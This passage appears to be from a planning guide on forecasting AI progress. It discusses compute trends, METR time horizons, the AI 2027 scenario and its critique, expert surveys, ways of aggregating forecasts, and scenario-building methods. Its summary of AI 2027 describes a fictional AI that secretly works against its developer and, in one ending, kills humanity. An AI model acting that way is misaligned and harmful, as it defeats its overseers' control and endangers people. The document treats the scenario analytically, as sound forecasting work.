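In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues find real predictive value in three forecasting inputs. Trends in computing power follow from the economics of hardware. Capital investment reflects bets by people who lose money if they are wrong. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used in training, have held with some regularity. The precise dates people derive from these inputs are much weaker, since they depend heavily on definitions and methods. Sarma and colleagues still take seriously that surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models have all moved towards earlier dates.

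Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model shows how solid inputs can still produce a date that shifts easily. She estimated when AI developers would have enough computing power to match an anchor, such as the capacity of the human brain, and her median was about 2050. Within six years, analyses that kept the model's structure but used newer trend data centred on about 2030, two decades earlier.

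The most dependable signals are the furthest from the outcomes planners care about. A ministry can count chips and data centres fairly accurately, but it cannot tell from the count whether AI will replace accountants. Sarma and colleagues accept that computing power alone does not determine what a system can do. The time horizon is closer to the outcome but noisier, and staff surveys about productivity are closer and noisier still. It makes sense to use the dependable inputs to check whether growth can continue, and the capability measures to estimate how far it has come. If the horizon projection needs a tenfold increase in computing power by 2028 and nobody is building the power stations to supply it, the projection is wrong however well it fits past data.

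### How trends break or speed up

Sarma and colleagues write that a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation could bring on another "AI winter", a long period of little progress. Several of these could happen at once. A fall in investment would slow data centre construction and, a year or two later, model training, so the planner shouldn't treat three healthy input trends as independent evidence that progress will continue.

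AI progress could also slow because people choose to slow it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this year for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. In August, the AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts would assume progress as fast as technically feasible. Before that, only some of its forecasters had allowed for slowdowns. Anyone who plans with the group's dates therefore has to account separately for the chance of a slowdown.

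On the other hand, AI can speed up the research that produces better AI. In the worked example, 2,000 hours arrives in July 2028 if the doubling time stays at four months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it arrives in November 2027. If each takes 10% longer, because the easy improvements run out, it arrives around the middle of 2029.

METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence so far that the speed-up has begun. The annual gain on the company's index of benchmark scores rose from about 15 points to about 29 around October 2025, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). The new pace was 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on METR's assumptions about how hard the test questions were, and 1.1 would mean almost no speed-up. In what it called a guess, METR attributed about 80% of the extra speed as of October 2026 to AI, and it thought other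 causes probably contributed when the acceleration began.

The trend also depends on which models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading. An outside planner who fits a trend to released products may therefore notice an acceleration several months late.

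METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but according to Infobae it has little confidence in this, having changed its mind several times during the investigation. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated that as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work does not speed up a whole company as much. A planner who used 12 instead of 1.9 in a growth model would get dates that are far too early.

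### How the authors built AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known attempt to turn trends like these into a scenario. It combines simulation models, the team's own judgement and a month-by-month story that Scott Alexander wrote up. Five research appendices and the simulation code accompanied the story.

In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to automate its own research, with a Chinese rival, DeepCent, some months behind. An AI that outperforms the best human programmers arrives in March 2027, and a superintelligent one arrives before the end of the year. The company then learns that its system may be working against it, and the story splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing and the AI eventually kills humanity. In the other, the company slows down and builds a system it can control, and people survive,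 but a very small group holds a great deal of power.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says a vague account of the future is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives readers specific hypotheses to examine, even if any particular one is improbable. AI 2027's authors wanted the story to be as plausible as that level of detail allowed. They set its overall pace close to Kokotajlo's median at the time they began writing.

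A timelines model also supported the dates. It estimated when a "superhuman coder" would exist, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's programming 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The first of the model's two versions extended the trend in METR's 80% time horizon until it reached a threshold that each forecaster chose. Lifland chose ten years, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. Lifland's threshold is about 80 times as long, or 6.3 doublings. At the model's 4.5 months per doubling, it takes more than two years longer to reach.

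The second version, which the authors preferred, started from the date when AI would match the best human scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. It then added estimates of the time needed to close the remaining gaps between doing well on that benchmark and doing the job. Both versions assumed that AI would increasingly speed up research along the way. A computer ran each version many times, drawing values from ranges the forecasters had set, to produce a distribution of dates.

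### The critique by titotal

Two months later a computational physicist who blogs as titotal (2025) published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Its main target was a curve to which each forecaster gave about 40% of the probability. On an ordinary exponential every doubling takes equally long. On this one each took 10% less time than the last, starting from 15 minutes in 2025 and a first doubling of 4.5 months. The doubling times add up to a finite total, 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, however many doublings there are. After t months the horizon is

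H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

and at 45 months it becomes infinite.

The starting value doesn't affect that date, so a model that began with a horizon of a nanosecond would reach infinity in the same month. When a Reddit user cut the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. If a model's most likely date barely depends on the present state of the technology, it mostly reflects the model's assumptions.

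AI 2027 gave two reasons for an accelerating curve. People seem to need fewer new skills to go from a week-long task to a year-long one than from an hour-long task to a week-long one, and METR's measurements had been rising faster since 2024. Titotal doubted that the first reason applied to AI, which has far more examples of short tasks to learn from, and thought the second was just as compatible with a one-off gain or a faster ordinary exponential. The argument that AI speeds up AI research could not support this curve, because the model already applied that effect separately to every curve. Applied to past years, the effect also implied that progress in 2025 was already 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own guess for the help researchers got from AI in those years was 3–30%.

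To show how little METR's eleven data points could settle, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them. The fits were practically indistinguishable, but one curve led to an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other to a horizon of a few months.

Without the research speed-ups, the model's accelerating curve from April 2025 gives an 80% horizon of about 2.4 hours after 13 months, and an ordinary exponential with the same start gives about 1.9. METR's figure in May 2026 was 3.1 hours, above both, on a revised test suite. The curves are still too close at that point for a noisy measurement to tell them apart. After three years, the accelerating curve gives about 9,900 hours and the exponential about 64. A planner who waits for the data to show which curve is right will probably have hardly any time left to act.

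In the preferred version, the write-up showed a logistic curve fitted to the RE-Bench scores, but the code did not use it. The forecasters entered their own estimates for the date when AI would match the best people, and those estimates differed considerably from the curve. Using judgement is legitimate, but readers had reason to think the estimates were calculated. Worse, people took a graph on the *AI 2027* website for the model's prediction, but it did not come from the model.

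### What the authors conceded

Lifland checked the critique before publication. He disagreed with parts of its method and philosophy. But he accepted that the graph did not represent the model, withdrew one argument for the accelerating curve and promised to correct the write-up. The authors replied that some objections to the first version were less serious because they preferred the second. By then Lifland had released an updated model, which titotal thought addressed a minority of the objections.

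Lifland had also never fully trusted the original model. Its median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but his own was 2030 because he had added time for mistakes he could not identify. In the August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, he wrote that he was glad he did. The group, which had built a new model by then, listed two "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from the time horizon: nobody knows what horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, and people disagree strongly about how far the trend will accelerate. Both are close to what titotal had argued.

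The August update added two more methods. One extrapolates the growth in AI companies' revenue. The other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extrapolate (uplift − 1). Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed for an automated coder at 20. On those estimates, (uplift − 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

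This method has a clearer threshold, but its starting value is much less certain. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for present uplift, from a METR study, was 1.04, while the average answer in Anthropic's April staff survey was 4. Starting from 1.04 with the same growth rate moves the date to spring 2030. Starting from 4 with a doubling time of three and a half months brings it forward to May 2027.

The three methods gave nearly the same date, but this agreement deserves only modest weight, though Kokotajlo took some comfort from it. The same few people chose the parameters for all three, the methods feed into one larger model, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before he set his own values. The authors disclosed this and added that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

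### The dates move later, then earlier

By January 2026 the forecasters' dates were well past the story's. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. Lifland had earlier given 2030 for the superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone, so his forecast had moved at least two years later.

In April the forecasts moved earlier instead, Lifland's median to mid-2030 and Kokotajlo's to mid-2028. Kokotajlo's reasons included METR's new suite, three newly measured models and a shorter estimate of the current doubling time. He had also been so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered his threshold for an automated coder from three years to one. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings, which at four months each makes the date about six months earlier. Part of the revision therefore came from a change in his opinion of what the measurements mean. In November,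 METR's report on Anthropic led the group to move its dates earlier again, to 2027.

Revising in both directions is a good sign in a forecaster, because someone who always revises the same way could have moved further the first time. But it makes planning harder. An organisation that rewrote its plan around each new median would have slowed down at the start of 2026 and sped up again in the spring, and a three-year programme cannot change pace that often.

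### Grading the scenario against events

The authors also compared the story's quantities with what had happened, estimated how fast reality was moving relative to the story, and stretched the remaining timeline to match. Something that takes 20 months in the story would take about 27 months at 75% of that pace and 33 months at 60%.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo put the pace at roughly 65%, which implied an automated coder in 2028. In August the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them. At 75% the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

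The authors also graded the story's events. The section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, held up well, but the one on mid-2026 did not. It has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and prioritizing computing power, and the authors had seen no sign of that. They had estimated that Chinese developers would be six months behind, which was close to the roughly seven months they now measured. They had expected the leading American company to be secure against criminal hackers and dissatisfied employees, but they judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was. Their largest numerical error was in predicting public attention to AI, although they suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it.

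The group deserves credit for checking its predictions in public, since few scenario writers check theirs at all. But the graders wrote the scenario themselves, chose the measures and dropped some older predictions from the August exercise. A single average also obscures how the coding and political forecasts went in different directions, and a government may care more about the politics.

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the story. They relied on one measure at one company, whereas the August average covered many, so both results can be correct. Kokotajlo's method of stretching the whole story by a single factor works badly here because it assumes that every part of the world runs early or late by the same proportion.

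### The cost of a year in the title

When *AI 2027* appeared, none of its authors had 2027 as their median. They argued only that it was a plausible year. But nearly a million people visited the site within weeks, and the title is largely responsible for both of Ord's complaints, that the press reported a precise prediction and that critics will dismiss the whole concern if 2027 is uneventful.

Now that the authors expect the critical year to be 2027, supporters may wrongly call the scenario a triumph if the date proves right, even if the politics or the endings turn out differently. Inside an organisation, people who think 2027 is too early feel free to ignore the whole scenario, including the parts about security and oversight that would matter just as much in 2035.

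Dates also have advantages. They forced the AI Futures Project to work out which steps must come before others and how long each takes. They made the grading possible, since nobody can grade a scenario as 25% slow if it has no dates. And a striking title attracts readers, which is a reasonable aim for a group that wants to influence governments. The group evidently thinks these advantages outweigh the drawbacks, because it put a year in the title of its next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*.

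A planning team already has an audience and doesn't need the publicity. It can date events in the scenario by the number of months since a milestone, such as the first automated coder, and name the scenario after its end-state. It can then list possible start dates in a separate table, with the growth rate and threshold behind each one. When METR publishes a new measurement, the team can update the table without changing the scenario.

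## Collecting expert judgement about dates and outcomes

A planner can extend a measured trend to estimate when AI might handle a year-long engineering project. No trend yet shows how many accountants would then lose their jobs, or how likely governments are to slow development before that point. Planners have to ask people for these estimates, and the results depend heavily on how planners word the questions and combine the replies.

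### Ways of asking

A survey puts the same questions to many people once. It is cheap and shows how far opinions spread, but the result depends on who replies and how they read the terms. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed. The definition required only that AI do a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person. A few months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts had given a median date of 2050, using a much stricter definition.

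Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method for questions with little data. Experts answer anonymously, read a summary of each other's reasons, and answer again. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to contradict a famous one. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a recent Delphi study in which a group led from MIT questioned 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. Delphi gives scenario writers reasons as well as numbers, but it takes time and experts drop out. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) used it to set research priorities, and of the 32 experts invited, 15 took part and 12 finished. Experts who see the group's answer may also move towards it without having learned anything.

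Neither method gives better forecasters more influence. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, devised one that does. Besides the real questions, experts answer ten or more "seed" questions whose answers the analyst already knows or soon will. For each quantity, they give a range that they are 90% sure contains the truth, plus a middle value. The analyst scores how well the ranges match reality (calibration) and how narrow they are (informativeness), and multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight. Anyone with very poor calibration gets no weight. Suppose an expert's 90% ranges miss the truth on five of ten seed questions. Someone whose ranges contained the truth 90% of the time would miss five or more only about once in 600 attempts, so the analyst can safely ignore this expert.

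Engineers and volcanologists have used Cooke's method for decades because they can write seed questions that resemble the real ones. Such questions are much harder to write about AI in 2040. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) judged conference attendees' forecasting ability with four near-term questions, including whether OpenAI would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2. Four answers are hardly enough to separate skill from luck, and skill at predicting games may not carry over to predicting unemployment.

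Another approach is to recruit people with a record of accurate forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters either finished a year in the top 2% of a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency or did very well on a public forecasting site (*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). They are useful for checking the judgement of specialists who have thought about one technology for too long, though they may know little about it themselves. In 2022 the institute ran a four-month tournament that brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts and rewarded persuasive reasons as well as accuracy (described by Hadshar and the institute). The two groups still disagreed widely about the risk from AI at the end.

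People can change their forecasts at any time on prediction platforms such as Metaculus, so planners get a figure that responds to news within days. The platforms work best on questions that close within a year or two. Nobody can check a forecast for 2045 until the 2040s, so forecasters have little reason to work hard on it.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. The survey asked about human-level performance in two ways. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). Others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation ("full automation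 of labor"). Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt it.

Each respondent gave three years, each paired with a probability. The analysts fitted a curve to each respondent's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 but did not publish until September 2026.

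| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why they aren't, but suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines would take over late. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction.

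Sarma and colleagues' RAND review describes the later date as including economic deployment, but the question explicitly excluded it. A planner should therefore treat the 69-year gap as evidence of how unstable the answers are, rather than as an estimate of how long deployment takes once the capability exists.

Another change of wording had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 10%, 50% or 90% chance, and the other half gave the chance by fixed years. For the question about tasks, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 with the second. Grace and colleagues do not know which wording is more accurate, so they weighted both equally. Anyone running a small survey can do the same by splitting the group in half.

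For the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 replies. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, and they predate 2026. Many respondents would probably give an earlier date than 2042 now. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier.

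### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people every month or so. This makes it easier to tell whether a shift in the results comes from people changing their minds or from a change in the sample. Among the 264 people who answered both the first wave in summer 2025 and the eighth in spring 2026, experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040.

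The panel's AGI dates are conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. A planner who copies the dates into a timeline unadjusted leaves out the one-in-five chance that this won't happen. With that chance included, the probability of AGI is about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065.

When people are asked to predict a panel's opinion, their answers can be mistaken for probabilities of the outcomes. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, panelists predicted how the panel's votes would divide between slow, moderate and rapid progress. The institute reported these shares as probabilities and had to issue a correction after readers noticed. The two are different because someone who is sure that 30% of the panel will vote for "rapid" may also be sure that "rapid" will lose.

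Planners can check some of the panel's answers against the trends. The experts' median date for an AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. When the survey opened, the best measured horizon at that success rate was 1.5 hours, so eight hours was 2.4 doublings away. Even at 207 days per doubling, the slowest rate in the earlier projection, AI would reach eight hours in September 2027. It would take until 2030 only if each doubling took at least 18 months. Some experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but the gap is another reason to suspect that the panel's AGI dates are too late.

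### Combining the answers

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a ministry asks three experts when AI will be able to do most office work. For each of several years, each expert gives the probability that AI will be able to do so by the end of that year. The figures are invented. The last row, the mixture, is the average of the three probabilities in each column.

| | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2055 | 2065 |
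|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 80% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Ben | 10% | 28% | 50% | 80% | 91% |
| Chloe | 3% | 6% | 10% | 33% | 50% |
| Mixture | 21% | 38% | 50% | 70% | 80% |

The experts' medians are 2030, 2040 and 2065, which average 2045, a date nobody on the panel proposed. The mixture of their forecasts gives only a 32% chance of arrival within ten years of 2045, with 38% before that period and 30% after. If the ministry plans only for that period, it will be less cautious than it thinks.

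Averaging more of the dates doesn't solve this. If Ana sees a 10% chance by the end of 2027, the three experts' 10% dates are 2027, 2030 and 2040, and the average falls in spring 2033. By then the mixture is well above 21%. The government in the earlier example accepted at most a 20% risk of being late, so a measure that takes four years would pass easily on the averaged dates but narrowly fail on the mixture. Taking the median probability in each column is no better, because it reproduces Ben's view and ignores the other two.

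The variance of a mixture of experts' distributions equals the average variance of the individual distributions plus the variance between their means. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that each part accounted for about half of the total across the panel's questions. A planner who uses one typical expert's range therefore understates the standard deviation by about 30%.

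A mixture can also be too wide. If Ana knows the laboratories and Ben knows the supply of chips, combining their knowledge should leave the ministry more certain than either of them, but the mixture treats their disagreement as ignorance. It also changes little when one expert becomes extremely confident. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and that it falls only to 5.05% if the first expert's estimate drops to 0.1%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2% and 1.0%. He could not use that method on the AI Impacts data because many of the fitted probabilities were practically zero or one. He chose the median, mainly for convenience, and had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

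For planning, I still shouldn't dismiss Ana's or Chloe's judgement without a reason, and the mixture is the simplest way to avoid that.

Averaging the experts' probabilities keeps every date that an informed person takes seriously. If Ben has the best record, the ministry can give him half the weight, which lowers the chance of arrival by 2030 only from 21% to 18%. The late dates in the average need more care. In the 2023 survey, the average probability of full automation of labour did not reach 80% until 2843, because a sizeable minority gave it little chance even in the distant future. The ministry should also average only answers to the same question, or the result will not describe any particular event.

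### Asking what happens if progress is slow or rapid

Two economists may both expect low unemployment in 2035, one because she thinks AI will improve slowly and the other because he thinks even very capable AI will create new jobs. Their unemployment forecasts alone don't show this difference. Researchers can bring it out with a conditional question, in which they ask both economists to assume a given pace of AI progress and predict what would follow.

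Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked for forecasts of the American economy under three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The respondents, who answered between October 2025 and February 2026, included 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 superforecasters.

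The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. Their median forecast for annual growth was 2.5% overall and 3.5% in the rapid scenario. In that scenario, they expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62.6% in 2025, and attributed about half of the fall to AI. Their 80% range for the 2050 figure was 45.5% to 61%. For the labour minister deciding on retraining places, 61% would be close to normal, but 45.5% would overwhelm any programme she could afford.

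Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do, and much less because they had different views of how fast it would arrive. Settling the date would therefore leave most of the minister's problem unsolved. However, the three scenarios describe what AI can do, and respondents had to judge how quickly companies would adopt it, so some of the disagreement about effects is about the timing of deployment.

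Conditional answers also stay useful when the expected dates change. The economists gave their 14% before most of this year's evidence appeared. A planner who now prefers 50% can keep their growth forecasts and change only the weights, which raises expected growth from 2.5% to about 2.9%, assuming the medians are close to the averages. The choice of scenarios still affects the answers, because anyone who expected AI to stagnate had to choose "slow", which already includes considerable progress.

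The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports expert forecasts for both slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The experts expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from about $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. Expected losses more than double in either case, so a police force can justify hiring more fraud investigators without predicting how fast AI will progress.

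Faster AI progress may not be what causes these differences, because a person told to assume it may also imagine weak regulation or an arms race and raise the estimate for those reasons. Sarma and colleagues recommend using conditions that decision-makers control, such as different levels of investment. The MIT-led Delphi study did something similar. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe on current trends, but only five if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. The two studies' percentages are not comparable, because "catastrophe" here included financial losses above $100 billion, which is far less severe than the death of a tenth of humanity.

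Conditional questions can also help to choose indicators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study in which superforecasters gave an 8% chance that AI would soon progress three times as fast as it had from 2018 to 2024. Their estimate was 18% if AI first outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

### How scenarios distort probability

Each detail added to a scenario makes it less probable, because more has to come true. But details also make a scenario easier to imagine, and people tend to mistake ease of imagining for likelihood. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland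 and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high, although an invasion was only one of many ways in which relations could break down.

A related error, the unpacking effect, occurs when people divide one possibility into several. Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students what share of deaths in America had natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes, which added up to 73%. Listing ways for something to happen makes it seem more likely, and listing obstacles can make it seem less likely. This may partly explain the 69-year gap in the AI Impacts survey, where people thought about surgeons and truck drivers before giving a date for all occupations.

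Philip Tetlock tested how working through detailed scenarios affects experts' probability estimates and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In one experiment, experts estimated whether Quebec would stay in Canada, then worked through detailed scenarios for the different outcomes. Afterwards, some of them gave mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to well over one. The open-minded experts whom Tetlock calls "foxes" were normally better forecasters than the "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big idea. But the foxes were more susceptible to this error because they could see some truth in every story.

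The same can easily happen in a planning workshop. Suppose participants read three AI scenarios and give them probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30%, with 10% for anything else, for a total of 130%. Dividing each figure by 1.3 gives 38%, 31%, 23% and 8%, which add up to 100%. But this keeps the bias towards the written scenarios, and 8% is probably far too little for the futures nobody thought of.

It is better to ask participants for probabilities before they read the scenarios, and to start with the broad question. They might put the chance of AI that can do most office work by 2035 at 40%, then divide that 40% among rapid job losses, slow adoption and everything else. Dividing the total ensures that the parts don't add up to more than the whole, but participants will assign too little probability to possibilities they have never considered. A second group can estimate each part separately,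 and the two groups can then discuss why their totals differ.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a scenario also counters the conjunction fallacy, but it can overcorrect because people often forget that each step becomes more likely once the earlier ones have happened. If each of the six steps in that example had a 95% chance instead of 80%, the chance of the whole path would rise from 26% to 74%.

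None of these remedies shows whether a particular change of mind was justified. Someone who had never thought about AI-assisted cyberattacks may be right to raise their estimate of the risk after reading a scenario about one. Some planners avoid this problem by not assigning probabilities to scenarios. Those who want probabilities can record each person's estimate before and after the exercise, and ask anyone whose estimate changed which fact or argument changed it. If someone can say only that the story was convincing, they should keep their earlier estimate.

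## Choosing a small set of scenarios

Trend projections and expert estimates leave a planner with far more possible futures than anyone can test a plan against. Nine yes-or-no questions about AI, for example, have 512 combinations of answers. Planners mostly use one of four methods to reduce the possibilities to a handful of scenarios, and the choice of method affects which futures they leave out.

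### Crossing two uncertainties

The best-known method spread in the 1980s and 1990s through Peter Schwartz, a former head of scenario planning at Shell, and his consultancy, Global Business Network. A group lists the forces that could affect its decision and ranks them by importance and uncertainty. It draws the top two as crossing axes and writes a story for each of the four quadrants.

The labour minister deciding on retraining places could build four scenarios from two questions: whether AI improves quickly or slowly, and whether it replaces office workers or mainly helps them do more. Each scenario combines an answer to the first question with an answer to the second. A group can do this in a day, and most people can remember four stories that rest on two questions.

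Using only two axes leaves out every other factor. If the group doesn't make an axis of how fast employers adopt AI, all four scenarios will probably contain the same assumption about it, and nobody will have discussed it. The axes also need to be independent. If rapid progress almost always leads to replacement, one of the four combinations is very unlikely, and the minister really has three scenarios. A group that argues a lot about dates may also be tempted to make "early or late" an axis, which leaves out the scenario where AI never arrives.

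### Removing impossible combinations

Morphological analysis, which the Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, can handle more factors:

1. List the factors and a few possible states of each.
2. Compare the states two at a time and mark the pairs that cannot occur together.
3. Strike out every combination that contains a marked pair.
4. Group the remaining combinations into families and write a story for each family.

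The second step saves most of the work because nine yes-or-no factors require only 144 comparisons, and each marked pair rules out a quarter of the 512 possible combinations.

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how the office used this method in 2023. The office took five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. Testing every outcome against every other left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, which removed a larger share of the combinations than the testing had.

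The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used the same method for the AI scenarios it published in July 2025. It started with 25 factors and kept nine, setting aside those it saw mainly as causes, such as a global recession, and those it saw mainly as consequences, such as job losses. A labour ministry would have to add job losses back before using the result.

Each of the nine had an exact test. For example, "automated AI R&D" meant that AI agents could make the whole research process at least three times as fast. The Centre then struck out combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It gave four examples of the rules it used, and those four alone remove 302 of the 512 combinations.

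The reasons for the rules vary a good deal in strength. One rule excludes a world without a safety treaty in which a single developer is a year ahead of everyone else while America's lead over China is less than a year. This could happen if the leading developer were Chinese, although it looks like a contradiction. Another excludes an AI arms race between the two countries before AI research is automated, but governments can race to build something that doesn't exist yet, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. A third excludes futures in which anyone can download powerful models but nobody misuses them on a large scale. The Centre considered such futures plausible but left them out because it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers and it wanted fewer scenarios.

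Together the rules shift the set towards early arrival. Half of the original combinations had no automated AI research, but only 42 of the remaining 210 lack it. This leaves the group with fewer slow futures to turn into stories, although the share is not a probability. Planners can reduce the problem by recording whether they struck out each pair as contradictory, implausible or irrelevant. Someone from outside the group can then try to write a believable story for each pair marked implausible.

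### Cross-impact balance

Morphological analysis only tests whether two states can exist together. Cross-impact balance, a method Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart published in 2006, also accounts for how strongly each state influences the others. Experts usually score each influence from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes).

The invented example below has three factors with two states each, which gives eight combinations. Each number is the influence of the state in the row on the state in the column.

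| | Rapid progress | Slow progress | Wide adoption | Narrow adoption | Strict rules | Light rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress | | | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Slow progress | | | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Wide adoption | +2 | −2 | | | +1 | −1 |
| Narrow adoption | −2 | +2 | | | −1 | +1 |
| Strict rules | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | | |
| Light rules | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | | |

To test a combination, the analyst adds up the rows of its three states. Each chosen state must score at least as high as its alternative. In the combination of rapid progress, wide adoption and light rules, rapid progress gets +2 from wide adoption and +1 from light rules, a total of +3, against −3 for slow progress. Wide adoption also gets +3. But the combination fails because light rules get −2 from rapid progress and −1 from wide adoption, a total of −3, against +3 for strict rules. On these scores, powerful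 AI in wide use leads governments to regulate it.

With strict rules instead of light ones, rapid progress and wide adoption each score +1 and strict rules score +3, so all three hold and the combination passes. The only other combination that passes is slow progress, narrow adoption and light rules.

The result can depend on a single judgement. Some experts may think that rapid progress makes governments loosen their rules because they fear falling behind a rival. The Government Office for Science says American policy has moved from safety towards growth. If the analyst changes the influence of rapid progress on strict rules from +2 to −2, and on light rules from −2 to +2, the fast future with light rules passes and the one with strict rules fails. A planner should therefore try other values for the scores that experts dispute and keep any scenario that passes under a reasonable alternative.

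Researchers have used the method to find gaps in well-known scenario sets. In 2012, Vanessa Schweizer and Elmar Kriegler applied it to the emissions scenarios the UN's climate panel published in 2000. They found that the four main storylines varied widely in consistency and that the set underrepresented futures with very carbon-intensive growth.

The method also takes a lot of work, since nine yes-or-no factors need 288 scores. When timing is disputed, a bigger problem is that it selects combinations that would last. Rapid progress under light rules might last only three years before new laws arrive, but a ministry would still have to get through those three years.

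### Choosing for diversity

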